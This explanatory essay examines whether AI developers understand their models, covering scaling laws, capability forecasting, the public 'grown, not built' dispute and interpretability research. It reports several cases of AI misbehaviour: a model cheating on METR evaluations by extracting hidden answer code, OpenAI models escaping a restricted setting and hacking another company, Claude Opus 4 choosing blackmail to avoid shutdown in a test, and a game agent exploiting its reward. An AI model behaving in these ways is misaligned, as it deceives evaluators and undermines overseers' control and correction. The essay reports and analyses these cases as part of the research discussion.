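# Do AI developers understand their own models? The dispute over "grown, not built"

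## How models are trained, and how far their abilities can be predicted

Frontier models are the most capable general AI models at a given time. The best-known families are OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Companies train these models by having a computer repeatedly adjust billions of numbers until the model performs well at a task such as predicting text. Because no engineer writes those numbers, many developers say that models are grown, not built, and that nobody fully understands them. Critics answer that the companies exaggerate, and that a product engineers design, test and sell cannot be that mysterious.

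People in this dispute use "understand" in at least four senses, and much of the disagreement comes from switching between them. The developers of a model that can multiply two-digit numbers may know the recipe, meaning the data, procedure and amount of computation that went into it. They may have predicted before training that a model of this size would be able to multiply. They may be able to explain the mechanism by tracing how the model gets from the digits in the question to the digits in the answer. And they may control the behaviour, so that the model reliably shows its working or refuses to multiply. A company that knows the whole recipe may still discover only after training what its model can do, and it can train the model to show its working without knowing how it multiplies.

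### What people choose and what training sets

Developers choose a model's architecture, which is the plan of its computing units and the connections between them. They also choose the training data and the objective, a formula for how wrong the model is. Training sets the weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds; developers do not write them. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, had 175 billion weights. When someone types a question, the model splits it into small pieces of text, called tokens, and uses its weights to compute other numbers, called activations, which differ from one input to the next. A neuron is a small computing unit that multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple function to produce one activation for each token.

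A model with a single weight can show how training works. Suppose the model predicts w × x, the weight starts at w = 0.5, and the data contain one example, in which x = 2 and the right answer is 3. The model predicts 0.5 × 2 = 1. If the objective is the squared error, its value is (1 − 3)² = 4. The gradient is the rate at which the error would change if w rose slightly. Here it is 2x(wx − 3) = 2 × 2 × (−2) = −8, and the minus sign means that a slightly larger w would lower the error. The update rule subtracts the gradient times a step size from w. With a step size of 0.1, w moves from 0.5 to 1.3, the prediction rises to 2.6, and the error falls to 0.16. Another step would take w to 1.46, and further steps would bring it closer to 1.5.

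People chose the rule, the step size and the example. Nobody chose 1.3. That is the fact behind the talk of growing, and taken alone it proves rather little, since the one-weight model holds no mystery for anybody: it multiplies by 1.3. The trouble comes with size. In a large model each step moves billions of weights at once, by amounts that depend on all the other weights, and after many thousands of steps a person can no longer look at a weight and say what it is for. (Whether researchers can recover the mechanism by studying weights and activations is a separate matter.)

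A language model's training objective is almost as simple as the squared error. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives an error of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives an error of 0.11. The formula has no term for arithmetic, French or computer security, but a model learns these to the extent that they help it predict text.

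The case for "built" rests mostly on post-training, the next stage, in which developers deliberately shape the model's behaviour with examples, ratings or rewards. They decide, for instance, that a model should follow instructions or refuse to help with weapons. They then write examples of the behaviour, pay people to compare answers, measure the result and try again if necessary. This works. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) found that people preferred the answers of a post-trained model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Engineers ordinarily call it building when they have a specification, a process for meeting it and a test of the outcome. But post-training uses the same kind of step as the toy example, in which people set the target and the computer finds weights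 that come closer to it. This gives developers control, often a lot of it, but teaches them almost nothing about the mechanism.

### Scaling laws, emergent abilities and the scoring objection

Developers can predict the training error itself very accurately. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained models of many sizes and found that error falls along a smooth curve as computation grows. Each tenfold increase in computation, if allocated well, cut the error by about 11%. Companies can use such regularities, called scaling laws, to train a series of smaller models and extend the curve to predict the error of a larger one before training it.

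According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's final error on a body of internal code from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It also used models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation to forecast how often GPT-4 would solve short Python exercises from a set called HumanEval. That forecast was close for most of the exercises, but OpenAI had left out the 15 hardest and predicted the logarithm of the success rate rather than the rate itself. The report also describes a case where extrapolation failed. Larger models had been worse at judging whether a bet was wise regardless of its outcome, but GPT-4 reversed that trend.

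*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. The paper collected scores from five families of models. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models' scores stayed near zero across several orders of magnitude of computation, then jumped at 13 billion weights. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at 68 billion. On a broad exam of academic knowledge, models with up to about 10 billion weights did no better than guessing, while those with 70 to 280 billion did far better.

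Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the scoring. When they marked GPT-3's arithmetic answers by counting wrong symbols instead of pass/fail, the jump became a gradual improvement. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance under pass/fail marking. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other giving full credit or none on multiple-choice questions. They also produced "emergent" jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

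A task with 10 independent steps illustrates the objection. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it completes the task with probability p¹⁰. At p = 0.5 that is 0.1%, at p = 0.9 it is 35%, and at p = 0.99 it is 90%. If only finished tasks are scored, steady improvement at each step looks like a long period of no progress followed by a leap. The logarithm of p¹⁰ is 10 times the logarithm of p, which is probably a large part of why OpenAI's forecast of log success rates worked well. It also suggests why the forecast had to leave out the hardest exercises, since a small model that never succeeds has a success rate of zero, which has no logarithm.

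This explains the jumps convincingly, but it is a weaker reply to people who worry about prediction. Someone who wants a working program, or fears a working cyberattack, cares about the whole task, and success on the whole task does jump. To predict the jump, a developer would have to know the steps in advance, measure p on small models and project it with some precision. Forecasting p as 0.9 when it is really 0.95 means predicting a success rate of 35% when the true rate is 60%. Schaeffer and colleagues also found their smooth measures after the larger models had been built and the jumps observed.

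### Forecasting particular tasks since 2025

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) tested how often the smooth trend occurs by re-examining 46 tasks on which an earlier team had reported successful forecasts. The usual method assumes that a model's score y on a task depends on its error x on held-back text through a formula such as y = a·exp(c·x) + b, which becomes a straight line that the developer can extend once the scale is suitably changed. Lourie and colleagues found a good fit for 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend, or jumped suddenly.

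Small changes in the set-up also changed the results. On one test, which asks for the sensible ending to a passage, two collections of web text looked equally good for training models when the researchers measured x on web text. When they measured it on program code, one collection appeared much better. On a test of common-sense questions, one research group's data showed a clean trend, while another's showed a curve that changed direction.

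The 39% figure does not estimate how often OpenAI or Google would fail, because the study reused data from two academic-style projects, and the largest models in one of them had only a billion weights. One line was flat only because the models were too similar to one another for a trend to show. Lourie and colleagues think better techniques may overcome the difficulty, and a large company may already have some that it has not published. Still, the study shows that a predictable error curve does not prove that abilities are predictable, so a developer has to check each task separately.

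### Time horizons

Other forecasters ignore training error and extend a trend across released models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals to do software, machine-learning and security tasks, and uses their times to set the length of most tasks. METR then runs a model six times on each task, fits a curve of success against human time and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

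In January 2026 METR (2026) estimated that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon had been about an hour in March 2025. Doubling every seven months from then would have given about seven hours by November 2026, roughly a quarter of the measured value. The comparison is loose because METR changed its tasks in between, and the old set gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours. Still, growth was exponential, as forecast, but the forecast rate was wrong, which led to a large error over 20 months.

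Forecasters who allowed for a faster pace came closer. Early in 2026 one of them gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. A month later METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours, and the forecaster responded with an essay titled *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. November's figure of 27 hours, at least on the new tasks, is not far from the median the forecaster had come to consider too low.

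But a horizon is an average and a poor guide to how a model will do on any one task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Even a perfect forecast of the horizon would not have shown which tasks fell into each group. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

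Forecasting a model's abilities before training is harder when testers cannot measure them reliably even afterwards. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model's estimated horizon was much longer if runs involving cheating counted as successes than if they counted as failures. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

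It is also unclear how far the trend extends beyond tasks that a computer can grade. METR's November update included work that calls for judgment, and the models did worse at it. When asked to design new evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google reported for work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam takes this as a refutation of the popular forecasts. It does show that a horizon is not the length of an ordinary work assignment, an interpretation METR itself warns against because its tasks are cleaner than real work, but the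 trend can still measure progress on well-specified tasks.

### The Zero Energy test

A recent surprise came from computer security. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, builds simulated networks for models to break into without human help. Its hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research, and the builders planted no weak route for an attacker to find. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released months earlier, never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute had spent five months on the network. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We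 expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

Scored pass/fail, the result looks just like an emergent ability, so the scoring objection applies, and partial scores might have shown the ability coming. Such scores exist for The Last Ones, an older and easier network from the AI Security Institute. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack on it as 32 steps in 9 milestones, and testers can record how far a model gets. With a fixed allowance of 10 million tokens, the average rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o (August 2024) to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The best single run in that period reached 22 steps. A pass/fail test would count all of these runs as failures. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, and the institute found that a newer version finished in 6 attempts out of 10.

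The formula from the scoring dispute illustrates how quickly this can happen. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, which they surely are not, a model with a 93% chance at each step would finish one attempt in ten. At a little over 98%, it would finish six in ten. People who followed the step counts had good reason to expect that some model would finish all the steps, but much less evidence about when.

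It is harder to tell whether progress on Zero Energy was also gradual. Solve counts do not distinguish a GPT-5.6 Sol that got nowhere from one that nearly got in. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute accepts that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, which would fit a model that was already partway there. A network without a planted route also has no obvious sequence of steps, so testers may not know what to give partial credit for until a model has found a way in. This is a practical form of the difficulty with smooth measures that Schaeffer and colleagues left open.

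The test conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than the testers intended. These are strong reasons not to treat the result as a forecast of attacks on real companies. The test conditions explain less of the gap between Sol and its successors, because all three models attacked the same network.

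The surprise on record also came from the institute, which had already raised its forecasts several times during 2026 and, as an outside tester, sees less than a developer does. OpenAI rated both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top tier of its own risk scale, and the institute's results support the rating. But OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating when it launched the finished model in November, so the rating measures the ability without showing whether anyone at the company had foreseen it before training began.

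## The public argument over "grown" systems, 2023 to 2026

The public argument has been more about whether anyone can explain what happens inside a model than about forecasts. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote that safety advocates often call AI models black boxes, meaning systems whose inner workings nobody can explain, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". It did not name the advancements. The sentence appeared in evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models and in a letter to President Biden. The letter's signatories included the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta.

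The claim helped the firm argue for open-source AI, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. A developer cannot take back published weights, so it would be reassuring if experts could read them. McNamara (2023), in *Open Source AI*, described the letter to Biden as a warning against restrictions on such models. In its *Written evidence on Large Language Models*, Andreessen Horowitz told the Lords that academics need open models because they cannot afford to train their own, and that overbearing rules could let China take the lead.

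Researchers who study model internals said they could not. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's team doing this work, replied that almost any machine-learning researcher "should have known that this statement was false". Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had made the same claim at a US Senate forum, admitted when pressed that it was not true. Carmack said he had not proofread the text and called it "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue".

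This account comes from *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). Its authors, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), campaign against building superhuman AI and have a reason to make their opponents look careless. But Casado and Carmack conceded a point against their own side, which makes their concessions easier to believe. As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, neither the firm nor the signatories have corrected the record with either government.

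Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, made a better argument that does not depend on the false sentence. He published it in June 2023 in a 7,000-word essay, which Gordon (2023) covered in *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen*. Andreessen sees AI as code that people build, own and control. The strongest version of the argument is that a model is a file of numbers, which does nothing until somebody runs it on a computer that somebody owns. The owner can restrict it, retrain it or switch it off without being able to explain any of its neurons. This kind of ignorance is also fairly common in technology. Bayer sold aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieved pain, and nobody took that to mean the drug was out of control.

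The argument's weak point is the word "control", because deciding whether a model runs is different from deciding what it does while it runs. An AI agent can also behave unexpectedly in far more ways than a tablet can. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped the restricted setting in which researchers were running them and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI then paused parts of its training for two weeks and kept some of its largest runs on hold for longer. Andreessen could cite the pause as evidence of control, but his critics could answer that the models had already broken out.

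### "Grown more than they are built"

The best-known statement of the opposing view is Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025. It quotes Chris Olah, his co-founder at Anthropic, as saying that AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Amodei wrote that a food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a person programmed it to, whereas nobody can say precisely why a model summarising a financial document chooses one word over another.

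Amodei compared training to growing a plant. A gardener chooses the species, water, sunlight and trellis, which determine roughly where the plant will grow but not its exact shape. Developers likewise set the conditions of training, and the model's mechanisms emerge from them. In a footnote he added that people understand many other systems, such as economies, snowflakes and the developing brain, in principle but not in detail, and can sometimes even control them.

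The footnote is more moderate than the essay's most quoted claim, that this lack of understanding is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Aspirin is a counterexample, as the footnote partly concedes. The combination of an unexplained mechanism and such a wide range of behaviour in one product may be new. The analogy also understates what researchers can do, since they can record every activation in a model and run it again with one number changed, which no gardener can do with a plant.

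Yudkowsky and Soares, whose phrase is "grown, not crafted", use that advantage to argue for pessimism. They think biologists know more about cells than AI researchers know about models, even though biologists cannot read out the position of every atom in a cell. They contrast models with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Its engineers could have explained what every number in the program meant, because they would not have added a part without knowing what it did. They write that interpretability research has reached less than a thousandth of that level. They admit that they did not calculate this figure, so it means little more than "not nearly enough".

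Deep Blue's engineers understood their program completely, which makes it a good contrast to grown systems, but they still could not have predicted its next move without running it. Had they been able to, they could have beaten Kasparov themselves. A system designed part by part can therefore surprise its designers, so surprising behaviour is not in itself evidence that a system was grown.

Leaders of rival companies have said much the same as Amodei about the gap in understanding how models work. OpenAI's Sam Altman told a summit in Geneva in 2024, "We certainly have not solved interpretability," a remark Axios quoted in *Behind the Curtain* (2025). Yudkowsky and Soares count Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among those who acknowledged the gap in 2025. Axios gave a more hopeful summary of the position of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that people will come to understand these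 machines better and find ways to control them.

Altman has also suggested that the gap matters less than it seems. Salvaggio (2025), in *The Black Box Myth*, quotes him as saying that we do not understand each other's brains neuron by neuron either, yet we know that people can follow rules and can ask them for their reasons. But a model's stated reasons may not be the real ones. Some models used to say that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9 and, if asked why, produced more arithmetic. Researchers at the independent laboratory Transluce looked inside a small model that made this mistake and found strong activations associated with dates and Bible verses, where 9:11 does come after 9:9. After they suppressed those activations, the model answered correctly.

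Not understanding a model's internals is also different from not knowing how AI will affect the world, though Axios put both under the heading of a "Great Unknown". The column moved from companies that cannot explain a model's choice of words to companies and a Congress that cannot tell how powerful AI will be in a year. Someone who knows exactly how a car engine works cannot predict from that where suburbs will be built, and an economist can measure a model's effect on employment without knowing anything about its neurons. So an executive who admits to being unsure about AI's consequences has not admitted to any ignorance of how it works.

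### Clark's creature and Sacks's charge

Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, went further than comparing AI to plants and called it a creature. Clark (2025) did so in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech to a conference in Berkeley that he published that October. He recalled being afraid, as a child, of shapes in his dark bedroom that turned out to be clothes on a chair when he put the light on. With AI, he said, we put the light on and find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", and anyone who refuses to believe the creature is real is sure to lose.

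Clark gave several reasons. Larger models had surprised him for a decade with what they could do. The newly released Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes acted as though it knew it was a tool, which he compared to a hammer coming off the production line and saying that it is a hammer. Models were starting to write code for their successors. He also cited an agent that OpenAI trained in 2016 to play a boat-racing game. It learned to circle through the same high-score barrel for ever, crashing and catching fire, because this earned more points than finishing the race. Clark sees no difference between that boat and a language model rewarded for being helpful.

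The boat illustrates a different problem, in which developers can explain a system's behaviour but fail to control it. Its developers had rewarded the agent for points when they wanted it to finish the race, so nobody had to look inside the agent to see what had gone wrong.

In a preamble to the published speech, Clark wrote that it was "not load-bearing" for him whether models are truly self-aware. A model that merely acts like a self-aware person worries him just as much, because in either case developers can neither fully explain nor predict what is going on inside it. This is a sober claim and the evidence supports it, but the word "creature" adds little to it. The preamble would fit a complicated and somewhat unpredictable machine equally well, an option Clark left out when he offered a choice between a creature and a simple machine. Clark did not quite keep to the preamble, because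 a later argument in the speech depends on self-awareness. He called the system that helps to design its successor "increasingly self-aware" and concluded from this that it will one day think for itself about how it wants to be designed, although he added that no system does this yet.

On 14 October David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, replied on X to the "creature" post, according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). Sacks wrote that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve a company or industry instead of the public. He also said the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", according to The Decoder's *Trump's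 AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

These are charges about motive and lobbying. Sacks did not say that anybody understands the models. He came closest to a technical claim in a post that August, which Axios reported in *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). He wrote that models were "still at zero in terms of setting their own objective function". This is right in one sense, since developers write the formula that training minimises. But the boat agent did not choose its objective either, and it still behaved unexpectedly. Sacks also wrote that people must prompt models heavily, verify the output and repeat the process, which is not how people usually describe a machine they understand. His post is consistent with the view that models are black boxes.

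Clark called the attack "perplexing", since Anthropic agreed with the administration on many things. He also compared transparency rules to the labels on food and medicine. Reid Hoffman, a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock, then called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and said that Greylock had invested in it. Sacks responded by attacking Hoffman's politics, calling him the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump (Nolan 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

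Amodei's reply on 21 October included claims that could be checked. The immediate dispute was over SB 53, a California law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety protocols and protects whistleblowers. Anthropic was the only major AI company to back it publicly before it passed. Amodei pointed out that the law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption.

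Anthropic's revenue was running at $7 billion a year, so SB 53 covered Anthropic and spared the startups that Sacks wanted to protect. That counts heavily against the simplest form of regulatory capture, in which a big company supports rules that only big companies can afford. A subtler form remains possible, because Anthropic already had a safety policy of the kind the law requires, and compliance probably cost it less than it cost any large rival without one. Sacks was also complaining about state laws in general, not only SB 53.

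Even if Sacks were right about the lobbying, models could still be opaque. Investors had made similar accusations against larger companies. In November 2023, the Press Herald reported that many investors saw Google's, Microsoft's and OpenAI's support for regulation as a ploy to lock in their lead. The investors have interests too. "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias, right?" Casado told Fortune (2024) after helping to defeat an earlier Californian safety bill.

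A motive is a good reason to check a claim. Researchers could see that Andreessen Horowitz's claim about black boxes did not hold up without knowing anything about the firm's investments. Anthropic's claim has held up better, because people at competing companies agree with it, including Nanda and Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who said in 2024 that it was "quite accurate" to say that we do not understand how neural networks work. The admission also has a commercial cost. Amodei notes in his April essay that opacity keeps models out of some financial and safety-critical work, and that the law bars them from some mortgage assessments because lenders must be able to explain their decisions.

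People who agree that models are opaque can also disagree about what legislators should do. Amodei argued in the same essay that governments should not yet make companies examine the insides of their models, because nobody could say what such a law should require. He wanted companies to disclose their safety practices and supported limits on chip exports to China. Somebody equally convinced that models are opaque might prefer licensing, strict liability or a ban.

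### The charge of mystification

Sacks thought frightening talk served one company's lobbyists. Critics from AI ethics think it serves the whole industry, by presenting a product as a marvel and shifting responsibility away from its makers. In *Enchanted Determinism* (2020), Alexander Campolo and Kate Crawford argued that describing AI as both superhumanly accurate and beyond explanation shields its creators from accountability. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, in *The AI Con* (2025), treat predictions of doom as another form of hype.

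Salvaggio applies the argument to an Anthropic safety test. Claude Opus 4 was told to act as an assistant at a fictional company and was shown emails in which an engineer planned to shut it down. The emails also implied that the engineer was having an affair. The test limited the model to blackmail or accepting the shutdown, and 84% of its responses described blackmail. Axios wrote that the company did not know why its machine "went rogue". Salvaggio answers that the testers had supplied the beginning of a story and that the model continued it.

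Anthropic openly described the scenarios as artificial in *Agentic misalignment*, its study of such behaviour, and wrote that it knew of no real-world cases. Fox Business still ran the headline *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios* in April 2026, after Sacks had appeared on the network to discuss the risk.

Salvaggio is probably right about what the prompt did, but "We know how that part works" claims too much. The same explanation would have fit if 84% of the responses had accepted the shutdown, since people write that story too, so it does not predict the figure for this model or the next one. Salvaggio also suggests that whatever is most common in the training data will be most common in the output, which leaves out the effect of post-training.

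Yudkowsky and Soares have a useful answer to explanations of this sort. Physics explains a car's differential, the gearing that lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds, but someone who asks how it works wants to hear about gears, not quantum fields. A model does associate words in a mathematical space, but saying so is roughly like answering the question about the differential with quantum fields.

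In the stronger half of the essay, Salvaggio separates interpretability from transparency. Companies know what data they trained on, how they judged that data and what hidden instructions they give a model before a user types anything. xAI, Elon Musk's company, gave its chatbot Grok much of its character with a line of plain English asking for "truthful and based insights". A company can publish such a line without being able to explain how the model's neurons work. Salvaggio recalls that years ago, campaigners who complained of black boxes meant things like a bank's automated loan decisions, and wanted to see the data and the criteria. If a company is asked about its training data and replies that nobody understands neural networks, it is avoiding the question.

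Amodei's October statement contains a mild example of what these critics fear. Answering the charge that Claude is politically biased, he wrote that models learn in ways "not yet well-understood" and that developers are "never fully in control of their outputs". Both claims are true, but they also work as an excuse. But he also cited two outside studies that compared Claude's bias with that of other models, and a company that accepts such comparisons leaves its product open to criticism.

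An admission of ignorance can also increase a maker's responsibility. A company that sells a product after saying publicly that it cannot fully predict it will find it hard to claim surprise when something goes wrong. Clark described AI as a creature, but he ended his speech by urging the public to force companies like his to share data on jobs, monitor their platforms for harm to mental health and children, and publish details about misaligned systems. Salvaggio's list of demands is different and starts with training data and hidden instructions, but Clark's also leaves responsibility with the makers. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of AI as a creature and describe it as a tool that people can and should keep under control. Their view also leaves the makers and users of AI responsible for it, whether or not anyone can explain how it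 works.

### The quarrel resumes in 2026

In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said on *All-In*, a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, that Amodei had predicted Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks, by then no longer Trump's AI adviser, repeated the charge of regulatory capture.

Amodei replied to Baker on X that whether regulation helps incumbents depends on its content, and that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and favour smaller ones. He denied that warnings like his were the main reason the public dislikes AI. He wrote that the fairest criticism was that AI companies had not yet delivered the benefits they had promised. Sacks then warned against "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that license American drivers, and predicted that models would wait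 in long queues for approval while China pressed ahead. Kahn sided with Amodei on regulation, noting that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them.

In Kahn's account, neither man argued about whether anyone can explain how a model works. Sacks had, however, changed his position on how powerful AI is. In his August 2025 post, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted as *David Sacks is correct* (2025), he dismissed artificial general intelligence as overhyped. A year later he wrote that Amodei considers frontier AI too powerful to distribute, while "we believe it is too powerful to centralize".

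## Looking inside models, and whether safety depends on it

The political dispute left out what researchers find when they look inside a model. Interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour by studying its weights and activations, first succeeded with networks that classify images. Between 2014 and 2020, researchers found single neurons that responded to recognisable things such as wheels. Amodei recalls in his April 2025 essay that one neuron detected cars based partly on whether wheel-detecting neurons were active below the car. When his colleagues at Anthropic began studying language models in 2021, they found a few neurons that responded to a single recognisable thing, but most responded to a mix of unrelated words and ideas.

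### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

The usual explanation for the jumble is superposition, the hypothesis that models store more concepts than they have neurons by spreading unrelated concepts over shared neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a survey of the field from September 2026, gives a toy example with three neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Neuron 1 has no meaning of its own, since it fires for both cats and chairs. A thousand neurons form 499,500 such pairs, but concepts can be confused when several are active at once. If neurons are either on or off, a cat on a chair makes all three fire, and so does a cat next to a loaf. The scheme therefore works only if few concepts are active at a time, which suits language because any given concept is irrelevant to most sentences.

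A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to undo this mixing. It takes the activations from one layer of the model, say 1,000 numbers, and turns them into a much longer list, say 64,000 numbers. Each number on the long list is the strength of one feature, a pattern of activations that ideally stands for a recognisable concept, and nearly all of them are zero. The autoencoder then multiplies each active feature's pattern by its strength and adds up the results to rebuild the original activations. If x is the original activations and x̂ the rebuilt ones, training minimises

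‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features),

where the first term is the reconstruction error and λ sets the price of each active feature. Earlier versions charged for the features' total strength, which made the autoencoder understate them, a flaw that Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, set out to fix.

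Suppose the three neurons have activations of 0.9, 0.9 and 0, and λ is 0.1. A "cat" feature with the pattern (1, 1, 0) and a strength of 0.9 rebuilds them exactly, with a loss of 0.1. Two features, one for each active neuron, would rebuild them equally well but with a loss of 0.2. Using no features would give a loss of 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62. So training favours the cat feature, even though no one has labelled any examples as being about cats. Researchers name the feature afterwards by looking at the passages that activate it most, or have another AI model do it, since there are far too many features for people to check them all.

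Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Features can represent quite subtle concepts, such as musical genres that express discontent. But Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so 30 million would be at most 3% of the total.

The rebuilt activations are also imperfect. Researchers can measure how much this harms the model by substituting them for the originals. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports that when researchers did this to GPT-4 with an autoencoder of 16 million features, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of the computation. On the scaling curve that Kaplan and colleagues found, a tenfold cut in computation raises prediction error by only about 12%, so the autoencoder had probably kept most of what GPT-4 used.

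### From Dallas to Austin

Identifying a model's features isn't enough to explain its answers. Researchers also have to find circuits, which are sets of connected neurons or features that together carry out one step of a computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced some of the circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They gave it the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it completed the sentence with "Austin". The model might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence, or it might have worked out the state first.

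Researchers first built a substitute for the model, with features in place of neurons. In the substitute, "Dallas" activated features for Texas, while "capital" activated features that favour naming a capital city. Together these activated features that favour "Austin" as the next word. At the same time, a shortcut led from Dallas to Austin without the Texas step.

The substitute gave the researchers only a hypothesis about Haiku, so they tested it by intervening in Haiku itself. If the hypothesis is right, suppressing a feature should weaken whatever depends on it and leave the rest unchanged. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model continued with something that was not a capital. In the most persuasive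 test, they ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features stood for California. When they returned to the Dallas sentence and turned the Texas features down and the California features up, the model answered "Sacramento".

Anthropic had earlier amplified a Golden Gate Bridge feature in one of its models, which then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. That shows the feature influences what the model writes. The swap is better evidence for an explanation, because the explanation predicted a particular new answer.

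Lindsey and colleagues admit that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are the successes, and even those explain only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Their interventions also guaranteed some of the agreement between features, so they put most weight on the model's final answers. Still, they could explain a good part of how a commercial model completed this sentence, which is more than you would expect if "nobody understands these systems".

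### Tests against simpler methods

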